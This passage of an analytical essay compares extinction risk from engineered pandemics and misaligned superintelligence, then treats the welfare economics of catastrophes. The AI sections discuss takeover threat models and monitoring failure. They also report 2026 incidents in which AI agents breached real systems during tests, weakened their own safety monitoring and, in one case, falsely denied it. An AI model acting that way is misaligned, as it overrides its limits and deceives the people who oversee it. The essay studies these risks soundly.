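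Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that these obstacles make extinction unlikely but argue that it remains possible. The 1918 influenza reached almost every human community, and an attacker could release more than one disease. Survivors might also die later, as food supplies and medical care broke down. They therefore assume that one in ten attacks that killed more than five billion people would end in extinction.

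The one-in-ten estimate is a guess, and it seems high. Such an attack could leave as many as three billion people alive, more than the world's population in 1900, and humanity would go extinct only if every surviving group died out. This objection is weaker if the estimate is for existential catastrophe, which would include a permanent collapse even if millions of people survived.

It also applies less to a danger that could spread without human carriers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water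 and infect people, animals and plants, so a remote island would offer much less protection. It is uncertain whether they could find enough food, because many nutrients also come in left- and right-handed forms.

Some of the scientists who signed the warning had once hoped to create mirror life. The signatories judged that it was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create it or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and could make long-lasting drugs, so the hard question is how close to a living mirror cell researchers should be allowed to go.

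## Superintelligence, and how it compares with engineered pandemics

An engineered disease would probably leave survivors in places it never reached, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might search for them. This difference helps explain why most forecasters consider AI a more likely cause of extinction than pandemics. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the case for that ranking is based on argument rather than a record of past disasters.

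### The argument in four premises

The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every person on Earth will die. A simplified version has four premises:

1. People will build superintelligence.
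2. At least one superintelligent system will be misaligned.
3. A misaligned system will gain decisive power, so that humans can no longer stop it.
4. Humans will not survive.

The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of extinction is the product of the four. For example, probabilities of 80, 50, 50 and 25 per cent give 5 per cent. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. If the four premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of almost 99.9 per cent to produce that figure.

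Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each of these has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, each would need a success rate of more than 68 per cent. Disaster here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years, so the result is not an estimate of extinction by 2100.

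### Will people build it?

Companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it. They can use AI to speed up their own research, and no known law of physics rules out superintelligence. One objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity, so progress on many separate skills would never produce a system that is superior overall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger doesn't depend on such a system, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, running much of the economy and controlling many weapons, might be enough.

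The technical objection has also become harder to defend now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Those systems are not superintelligent, but their results narrow the range of capabilities at which current methods could stall well short of superintelligence.

A better objection is that humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope it will, and propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban would last, because governments would have to agree that the danger is real, draw a line between permitted and forbidden systems, and resist cheating to gain an advantage while others complied. But Cappelen and colleagues set a very demanding test, since they require the ban to hold for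 thousands of years. To prevent extinction by 2100, it would have to hold for 74 years, and even a shorter ban would give researchers more time to work on alignment.

### Will it be misaligned?

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the book's comparison with evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and provides no energy. Training could similarly produce a system whose goals are only loosely connected to human welfare, and people might not notice until it had far more power than it had during training.

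A superintelligent system could threaten humanity without hating anyone. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Unlike evolution, however, AI developers can pause training, test a system in unusual situations and change what they don't like. They can also use current models to help align the next ones, which Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods may fail on the first system strong enough to do so. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), one of the claims their book's argument needs is that nobody can try again after the first fatal mistake.

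Kraus answers that the reply assumes a sudden jump in ability. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, methods that worked on one have a good chance of working on the next. Much of the disagreement about alignment therefore concerns how abrupt the transition will be. Gradual progress helps less if developers can't trust their tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

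Several incidents in 2026 bear on this premise. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. In October, ABC News reported two more OpenAI cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

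Capable agents do sometimes act in ways that their makers clearly didn't want. Such behaviour falls well short of a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards disaster doesn't automatically support the other steps.

METR judged the risk more directly in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, humanity is safe for now mainly because the third premise is false of today's models, and that protection will weaken as the models improve.

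### Could it take control?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and an AI system can copy itself in minutes. It could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing people. One language model with an account on X asked for money to hire a server, and by September 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations.

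Still, greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. Inventing a weapon usually takes physical experiments, which a superintelligence could plan better but couldn't always speed up. Companies could guard their models more closely, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the powerful ones for signs of plotting. A superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI agents. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung points out that some futures with many superhuman systems don't fit any of Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories. If humanity survives in some of those futures, their method overestimates the risk.

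Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the other agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. That would require most of them to be misaligned too, which again depends on how hard alignment is.

Another reply is that monitoring has to keep working. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 7 per cent by 2100 and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. Better monitoring methods would lower the yearly chance, while more capable AI systems would raise it.

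Taking control might also require much less violence than killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, where nine million people came under German rule after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. An AI would need some equivalent, whether robots, human followers or control of systems people can't live without.

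### Would anyone survive?

A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied this last premise in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to.

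The RAND team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. It considered pathogens a plausible threat, since someone could probably design a combination that killed nearly everyone it infected. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team could not rule this out.

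The clearest threat, though it gets little attention, was the release of industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The study found this physically possible but did not establish how AI would help bring it about.

In all these scenarios the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. The last requirement would be a serious obstacle at present, because data centres need people to supply electricity and repair machines. But an AI could combine methods. In one of the study's examples, a disease wouldn't have to kill everyone if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining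 population centres.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND study examined the wrong sequence of events. It argues that an AI would first take control, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. This is a good objection, but it assumes the third premise. The obstacles RAND identified matter most while an AI is still trying to take control, and much less afterwards.

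RAND's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident also applies only to its three scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to die as a side effect, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land. In a fictional scenario in their book, an AI starts a pandemic while taking control and later covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Human survival then depends on whether a dominant AI has any reason to leave people room.

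Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that it might. Suppose an AI cares nothing for people but wants something they produce. It can seize everything now, after which people produce little, or it can take a moderate share every year, like a ruler who taxes subjects. Let *S* be what it gains in the first year by seizing everything, *s* what it gains in each later year if it does so, and *T* its yearly gain from taxing. The discount factor δ (delta) is the value it places on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if

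$$\delta(S-s)\ge S-T$$

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, then the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. A machine that can run indefinitely has good reason to be patient, so Thompson expects it to behave more like a self-interested autocrat than a raider. The same formula applies where several AI systems compete and people can flee from one to another. Even if an AI had only one chance to steal, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to live, and it might then pay them in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor escape it.

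The argument is weakest in its assumption about *s*, which is only 10 in the example because seizing everything ruins the human economy that the AI depends on. Suppose instead that the AI can replace people with machines that produce 50 a year on the same land. Seizing everything then brings in 100 the first year and 50 every year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from taxing, so the AI gains more by seizing everything, however patient it is.

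Thompson expects human work to stay useful even if an AI is better at everything, because the AI could leave routine tasks to people and concentrate on harder ones. This is the economic principle of comparative advantage, which implies that the AI gains more by trading with people than by leaving them idle. But it might gain even more by using the land and energy they need for something else.

Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from humans, people could bribe it to limit the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they would offer. Where the argument succeeds, people survive but are permanently ruled by an AI, and this disempowerment is still an existential catastrophe. Thompson's model therefore gives more reason to lower an estimate of extinction than an estimate of AI takeover.

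*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Evidence since then has strengthened the first premise considerably and the second somewhat, but the third and fourth still rest mostly on reasoning about systems that don't exist.

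### How forecasters rank the two risks

Most published estimates that split the total risk by cause rank AI as the largest risk. The table shows three sources, with separate estimates for two kinds of event from the 2022 tournament.

| Source | Event | AI | Engineered pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |
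| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was less than three times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen, but that extinction from AI was 38 times as likely. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to kill everyone, compared with one in 80 for engineered pathogens. This difference accounts for most of the gap between their extinction figures.

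Estimates differ on whether engineered pandemics are the second-largest risk. Superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074 per cent, more than seven times their figure for engineered pathogens, while Ord put nuclear war at a thirtieth of his pandemic figure. The organisers asked about pathogens in a survey separate from the main tournament, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so the pathogen figures may reflect less debate than the others.

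Effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, may have raised some of the estimates without causing AI to rank first. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. But only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had, and they also ranked AI first.

### Why AI usually comes first

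A virus can evolve, but it can't study a government's plans or deliberately evade a quarantine. If a vaccine fails against a new strain, researchers can develop a better one. People who designed a pathogen could try to make it resistant to known medicines, and they might release another one later. A superintelligence could respond to each new defence as it appeared, perhaps before anyone had finished building it. It could also behave well until people could no longer stop it.

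Isolation protects people from most diseases because a pathogen reaches a remote island only if something carries it there. An AI that controlled drones, satellites or human followers could search for the island. This difference matters more for extinction than for a global catastrophe, which is consistent with the superforecasters' figures. The difference wouldn't matter if the AI had no interest in the survivors and didn't need what they lived on.

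Centuries of epidemics, all of which left survivors, and decades of mostly failed biological attacks give forecasters a reason to choose low numbers for pandemics. Superintelligence has no record at all, so a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on their starting point, as it did for the sceptics and the worried group in 2023. The lack of a record also lets some forecasters keep very high estimates, which raise the average, though it doesn't make AI more dangerous.

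An engineered pandemic could kill everyone only if skilled people set out to do so or a laboratory accidentally released an extraordinarily dangerous organism it had made. Very few groups have ever wanted human extinction, and almost everyone has incentives not to make such a pathogen. Misaligned superintelligence, however, could come from ordinary companies trying to make a useful product before their competitors do, and some of the world's richest firms have incentives to build more capable AI.

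However, if the two technologies were equally tempting, AI might well be easier to control than engineered pandemics. Only a few companies can currently train the most advanced AI, and they need large data centres that governments can find, while dangerous biological work can be done in a much smaller building.

Superintelligence is more tempting to build than a more lethal virus because its possible benefits are much greater. The world would lose little by never making such a virus, and it can keep most of biotechnology while banning a few kinds of experiment. Giving up superintelligence might mean giving up new medicines, faster growth and better defences against other disasters, including pandemics. Vermeer rejects halting AI development for this reason, even though his team could not rule out extinction. These possible benefits make it more likely that someone will build superintelligence,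 and harder for a government to justify stopping them.

### When an AI uses a pathogen

The two risks overlap, because a misaligned AI might use an engineered disease to kill people, and human attackers might use an obedient AI to design one. Cappelen and colleagues count misuse by terrorists as AI risk, but accept that another label might be suitable if AI added only slightly to what the terrorists could already do.

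Suppose a forecaster divides the ways in which humanity could go extinct by 2100 into four that can't occur together. The figures are invented.

| Cause of extinction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, without a pathogen | 2% |
| Misaligned AI, using an engineered pathogen | 1% |
| People using an engineered pathogen, with essential help from AI | 0.5% |
| People using an engineered pathogen, without AI | 0.5% |
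| Total | 4% |

If "AI risk" means every case involving AI, it is 3.5 per cent. If "pandemic risk" means every case involving an engineered pathogen, it is 2 per cent. Adding them gives 5.5 per cent, which is too high because the two middle rows, worth 1.5 per cent, appear in both. The correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

$$3.5\%+2\%-1.5\%=4\%$$

The ranking also depends on how an analyst classifies the cases. Classifying each case by who decided to cause it gives 3 per cent for AI and 1 per cent for people. If every case involving a pathogen counts as a pandemic instead, the result is 2 per cent each for AI and pandemics.

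The same mistake can exaggerate the benefits of prevention. If better control of DNA synthesis and stronger medical defences halved all three pathogen rows, the total would fall by 1 percentage point. If alignment research halved both misaligned-AI rows, the total would fall by 1.5 points. Together, the two programmes would lower it by 2.25 points, not 2.5, because both reduce the risk of a misaligned AI using a pathogen. But an analyst who credits biological defences only with preventing human attacks would miss half of their value in this example.

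### What would reverse the ranking

The risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics on Ord's figures, and 38 times on the superforecasters' extinction figures. In each case, the AI risk would have to fall, or the pandemic risk rise, by more than that factor to reverse their order.

A lasting international ban on superintelligence could make engineered pandemics the larger estimated risk, especially if biotechnology kept advancing. Strong evidence that alignment works could do the same. METR's judgement about current models isn't such evidence, because it depends mainly on what the models can't yet do. A low risk estimate would be more convincing if it came from testing systems that were able to take control and had plenty of opportunities to do so, but couldn't tell they were being tested.

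Progress on alignment could raise the risk from engineered pandemics. An AI that reliably did what its users wanted would be less likely to take over, but it could also be more useful to someone trying to cause a pandemic. In the example above, suppose alignment research cut the two misaligned-AI rows by three-quarters, to a total of 0.75 per cent, while cheap and obedient AI doubled the chance of an AI-assisted attack to 1 per cent. Extinction caused by people with pathogens would then be twice as likely as extinction caused by misaligned AI. Whether this happened would depend on how well companies and governments prevented attackers from getting dangerous help from AI.

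A biological discovery could also change this ranking. If someone created mirror bacteria, isolation might no longer protect people, which would remove one of the main reasons for ranking pandemics below superintelligence.

The estimates for AI and biological risks are much closer for disasters that leave survivors. The superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100, including natural diseases, at 1.8 per cent, compared with 2.13 per cent for AI and 4 per cent for nuclear war. A government that wants to prevent the death of a tenth of its people could reasonably rank the three dangers differently from one that is trying to prevent extinction.

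## Why extinction is not a very large recession or war

Economists usually measure the harm from a bad event by asking what share of their consumption people would give up each year to avoid it. The method works well for recessions and, with some adjustment, for wars. To value extinction, economists also have to decide how much better it is to be alive than not to exist, and they can't get that number from studying recessions.

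### What recessions and depressions cost

Lucas (2003), in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, imagined a consumer whose spending rises and falls around a steady upward trend, as average American spending did between 1947 and 2001. Suppose someone could remove all the ups and downs without changing the average. The share of consumption that the consumer would give up in return is roughly

$$\lambda \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2$$

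where γ is the curvature of utility and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of spending around its trend. In the American data σ was 3.2 per cent, so with a γ of 1 the answer is about 0.05 per cent of consumption. Even with a γ of 4, the top of the range Lucas cites, it is only 0.2 per cent. By comparison, Lucas valued an end to 10 per cent inflation at 1 per cent of income.

The cost is small partly because good years offset bad ones. But Barlevy (2004) argues in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* that fluctuations can slow long-run growth, which would make the cost about 100 times as large. Barlevy (2005) concludes from later research that Lucas's estimate was significantly too low, but accepts that governments might still gain little by trying harder to reduce fluctuations.

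Lucas's data also came from a calm period in a lucky country. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) looked for falls of at least 15 per cent in GDP per head in 35 countries over 100 years and found 60, which is a 1.7 per cent chance per country per year. Most came with the two world wars and the Great Depression. The average fall was 29 per cent, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, were 64 per cent. *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro 2009) estimates that people would give up around 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, a far higher cost than Lucas estimated.

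Financial markets offer some evidence that people fear such disasters. In seven large economies, shares have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. With a γ of 4 and only ordinary fluctuations, Barro's model predicts a gap of 0.16 points. Adding disasters raises the predicted gap to 3.6 points, or 5.4 after allowing for company borrowing.

The same method can't measure how much investors fear extinction. Shares do worse than government debt in a depression, so an investor who expects one will pay more for the debt. Extinction would make both worthless, so an investor who expects it has no reason to prefer either. Barro makes the related point that nuclear war could raise or lower interest rates, because it would make both economic collapse and government default more likely.

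### Adding survival to the formula

Calculations like those of Lucas and Barro take it for granted that someone will be there to consume. The Australian Treasury lecture drops that assumption by adding a survival term to the standard formula for a society's welfare:

$$W=E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility people get each year from consumption *c*, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate on future utility. *S* is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, and *E* means expected value. A recession lowers *c* for a few years, whereas extinction sets *S* to 0 permanently, which makes every later term zero.

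If the hazard rate is a constant *h* that doesn't depend on consumption, the chance that humanity still exists at time *t* is *e*^(−*ht*). For a known path of consumption, the formula becomes

$$W=\int_0^\infty e^{-(\rho+h)t}\,u(c_t)\,dt$$

The hazard rate is added to the discount rate. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used this result. Nicholas Stern, who led it, thought it wrong to give people's wellbeing less weight because they live later, but accepted that they might never exist. The Review therefore discounted future wellbeing by 0.1 per cent a year. It discounted future consumption faster, on the assumption that later generations would be richer. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year implies about a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction per century, which falls between the tournament experts' 6 per cent by 2100 and Ord's one in six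 for existential catastrophe.

Treating extinction as part of the discount rate is reasonable for a dam or a railway, which has no effect on whether humanity survives. It is not enough for a policy on AI or dangerous pathogens, because the purpose of the policy is to change *h*. The analyst then has to know what each extra year of human existence is worth.

### How much better is living than not existing?

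Valuing a recession means comparing two situations in which people are alive but consume different amounts, which requires only the curvature of utility. Valuing extinction means comparing being alive with not existing, which also requires the level of utility.

Economists often write utility with a constant *b* added to it:

$$u(c)=b+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

or *b* + ln *c* when γ is 1. In a recession *b* makes no difference, because it is the same before and after the fall and cancels out. In an extinction it does not cancel. Suppose we leave it out, set γ to 2 and call today's consumption 1. Utility is then −1 a year. Since extinction replaces −1 with 0, the formula treats the death of everyone as an improvement.

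Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, describe how Hall and Jones (2007) used the constant *b* to study health spending. Hall and Jones set the utility of death at zero and made *b* large enough to give ordinary life a positive utility. An analyst can choose *b* using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Most estimates of the VSL are between three and ten times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about seven. If we ignore discounting within a lifetime, this means that people value a year of life at roughly three to ten times what they consume in it.

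If a year of life is worth five times yearly consumption, *b* is 5 when γ is 1 and 6 when γ is 2. Both versions fit what people pay to avoid small risks, but they give very different values for very poor lives. American consumption per head was about $41,000 in 2017. With a γ of 1, life is no better than not existing once consumption falls to 0.7 per cent of that level, or about $280 a year. With a γ of 2, this happens at 17 per cent, or about $6,800 a year. Many people in poor countries live on less than $6,800 and plainly think their lives worth living. An analyst who takes *b* from American wage data and applies it to the whole world can therefore make a serious mistake, even if the American estimate is accurate.

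### Three losses on the same scale

With a value for *b*, we can compare a recession, a depression and extinction. Suppose γ is 1, the discount rate on utility is 2 per cent a year, a year of life is worth five times yearly consumption, and consumption would otherwise stay at its present level. Losing 1 per cent of consumption for one year then reduces utility by about 0.01 units, so one unit of utility is worth about a year's consumption.

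In a recession that cuts consumption by 5 per cent for two years, people lose −ln 0.95, or 0.051 units, each year. After discounting, the total is about 0.1.

A disaster on the scale of Barro's might cut consumption by 30 per cent for five years, after which consumption would recover steadily over the next ten. The loss starts at 0.36 units a year and totals about 3.2 units, not counting any deaths.

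Extinction now removes 5 units a year for ever:

$$\frac{5}{0.02}=250$$

Extinction is therefore about 2,500 times as bad as the recession and nearly 80 times as bad as the depression. The loss is also five times the discounted value of all future consumption, which is 1/0.02, or 50. This is possible because the value of a life is not an amount that anyone could actually pay. Martin and Pindyck note a similar result for single countries, where the VSL multiplied by the population can easily exceed the value of GDP over the next 40 years.

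The loss from the depression depends heavily on the recovery. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, which studied 24 countries over more than a century, found that countries later recovered only about half of the fall in consumption. If consumption in the example recovered to 85 per cent of its old level and stayed there, the loss would be about 9.9 units instead of 3.2. That is still far smaller than the loss of everything, but the study's finding shows that real disasters are less temporary than the usual contrast with extinction suggests.

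The cost of extinction depends on several other assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Change to the example | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| A year of life is worth 3 times yearly consumption | 150 |
| A year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption | 500 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 100 |
| Discount rate of 1% | 500 |
| Discount rate of 0.1% | 5,000 |
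| Consumption would have grown by 2% a year | 300 |
| Humanity would still have faced a hazard of 0.18% a year | 229 |
| Extinction happens in 50 years | 92 |
| Only people now alive count, with 40 years left each | 138 |

The discount rate matters most, and growth matters little because most of the value comes from being alive at all. With a γ of 2, which makes extra consumption worth less to the rich, growth of 2 per cent a year would add 25 units instead of 50.

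Extinction is also much less likely than a depression, which narrows the gap. At Barro's rate of 1.7 per cent a year, disasters like the one in the example would cause an average loss of 0.05 units a year if people fully recovered, and 0.17 if only half of the fall was reversed. The superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is nearly 0.013 per cent a year, for an average loss of 0.03. The experts' 6 per cent is about 0.08 per cent a year, for a loss of 0.2. So at a 2 per cent discount rate, depressions are the greater concern if the superforecasters are right, even before counting war deaths, and extinction is if the experts are right.

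### When permanence matters

The higher the discount rate, the less it matters that nobody can recover from extinction. At 2 per cent, everything more than 200 years from now contributes less than 5 of the 250 units.

Suppose a plague killed nearly everyone and the population took 200 years to return to its old size. If we add up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, the plague could reduce the total by up to about 245 units, almost as much as extinction would. At a lower discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the plague would reduce it by at most about 900 units, compared with 5,000 for extinction.

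An analyst can claim that the loss of the distant future makes extinction far worse than a disaster with a few survivors only by using a discount rate much lower than 2 per cent and counting people not yet born. At 2 per cent, the analyst can still say that extinction is terrible because it would kill everyone now alive and prevent the next few generations from being born.

### Why catastrophes can't be valued one at a time

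Governments face several catastrophes at once. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when the projects to prevent them are large, a government can go badly wrong by comparing each project's benefit with its cost separately and funding every one that passes.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will strike on the same future date unless prevented, and each will halve consumption. There is no discounting and γ is 2. If only one were coming, people would give up 33 per cent of their consumption, both now and on that date, to prevent it. With both coming, they would give up 40 per cent to prevent just one of them, because the other would leave them poorer, so whatever they could save would be more valuable to them.

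Yet they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, not 80. Paying for the first project leaves them with less, so the next sacrifice hurts more. If each project costs 35 per cent of consumption, each looks worthwhile on its own, but people do best by paying for just one, because the other is then worth only 33 per cent of what remains.

Martin and Pindyck then develop a general rule for catastrophes that can strike repeatedly at random times. Let *w* be the share of consumption that people would give up to prevent a catastrophe and τ (tau) the share that prevention costs. They convert both into utility:

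$$B=(1-w)^{1-\gamma}-1,\qquad K=(1-\tau)^{1-\gamma}-1$$

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{1+\text{sum of the }B\text{s}}{\text{product of the }(1+K)\text{s}}$$

The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply, which can produce odd results. Suppose γ is 2, preventing catastrophe A is worth 50 per cent of consumption and costs 33 per cent, and preventing either B or C is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent.

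| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A government that could afford only one project should prevent A, but the best choice overall is to prevent B and C and not A. A government that started with the most valuable project and then considered adding others would never find this combination.

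Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose a society faces a long list of identical threats, and preventing each one is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. With a γ of 2, it should prevent only about 17 of them, and with a γ of 4, only six.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven real dangers, using numbers they call rough. With a γ of 2, preventing all seven would be worth 34 per cent of consumption, although the values of preventing each one alone add up to 46 per cent. The best policy would prevent a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a γ of 4, it would add climate and drop bioterrorism and storms, because a more risk-averse society cares more about rare but very large losses. The estimates of probability and cost are too uncertain to base a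 budget on, but the results show that a government's priorities can depend on γ even when it has settled every fact about the dangers.

The problem disappears when γ is exactly 1, the value used to compare the recession, the depression and extinction. Each project can then be judged separately. But this is a convenient special case, since Martin and Pindyck cite research in finance and macroeconomics that puts γ between 2 and 5.

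Most policies only make a catastrophe less likely. With a γ above 1, halving the chance of one is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. In the example with a γ of 4, people would give up 31 per cent of consumption to eliminate the threat of a major virus and about 21 per cent to halve it.

In this model every catastrophe leaves people alive to face the next one, which is why other dangers make each project more valuable. A second extinction risk has the opposite effect, because surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

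### What deaths add

Many catastrophes kill people without making the survivors much poorer. The 1918 influenza killed 4 to 5 per cent of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption. A calculation based only on consumption would count it as a minor event.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. Let *s* be the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption. An event that kills a share φ (phi) of the population at random is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by

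$$1-\left[1+s\varphi(\gamma-1)\right]^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

With an *s* of 7 and a γ of 2, killing 5 per cent of people is equivalent to cutting everyone's consumption by 26 per cent, and killing 10 per cent to cutting it by 41 per cent. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would give up more than 10 per cent of their consumption every year to eliminate major pandemics. Much of that willingness comes from the background risk of economic disasters.

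Deaths would also make up most of the loss from a war in the earlier comparison. If the war cut consumption by 30 per cent and killed 5 per cent of the population, each of whom had 40 years left to live, the deaths would add about 7 units to the 3.2 from lost consumption.

The formula equates the death of 100 per cent of the population with an 88 per cent cut in consumption, which far understates the loss from extinction. Martin and Pindyck assign death a value above zero because the dead leave their wealth to children and others who go on benefiting from it, but extinction leaves no heirs. Their method also relies on each person's chance of death being small, which is true even in a severe pandemic but not in an extinction.

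The same worry applies to the 250 units, which also depend on a VSL. A worker who accepts a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay expects their family, friends and country to survive if they die. Nobody has measured how much more pay that worker would want if everyone else would die too.

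## Fat tails, unknown probabilities and the dismal theorem

Martin and Pindyck's rule for choosing which catastrophes to prevent needs a probability for each one, but nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst catastrophes. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this ignorance can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, a sure unit of future consumption has an infinite expected value, whatever the discount rate. He called this the dismal theorem. He was writing about climate change, but the proof applies to any danger whose damage has no known upper limit.

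### How the infinity arises

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and *c* in the future, where

$$c=e^{y}$$

and *y* is the total growth between the two dates, which may be negative. If γ is again the curvature of utility, one more unit in the future is worth

$$c^{-\gamma}=e^{-\gamma y}$$

relative to one more unit today. The expected value of this quantity is the amount people would give up now for one sure unit later. Weitzman also discounts future utility, but that only multiplies the answer by a constant, so it can't make an infinite answer finite.

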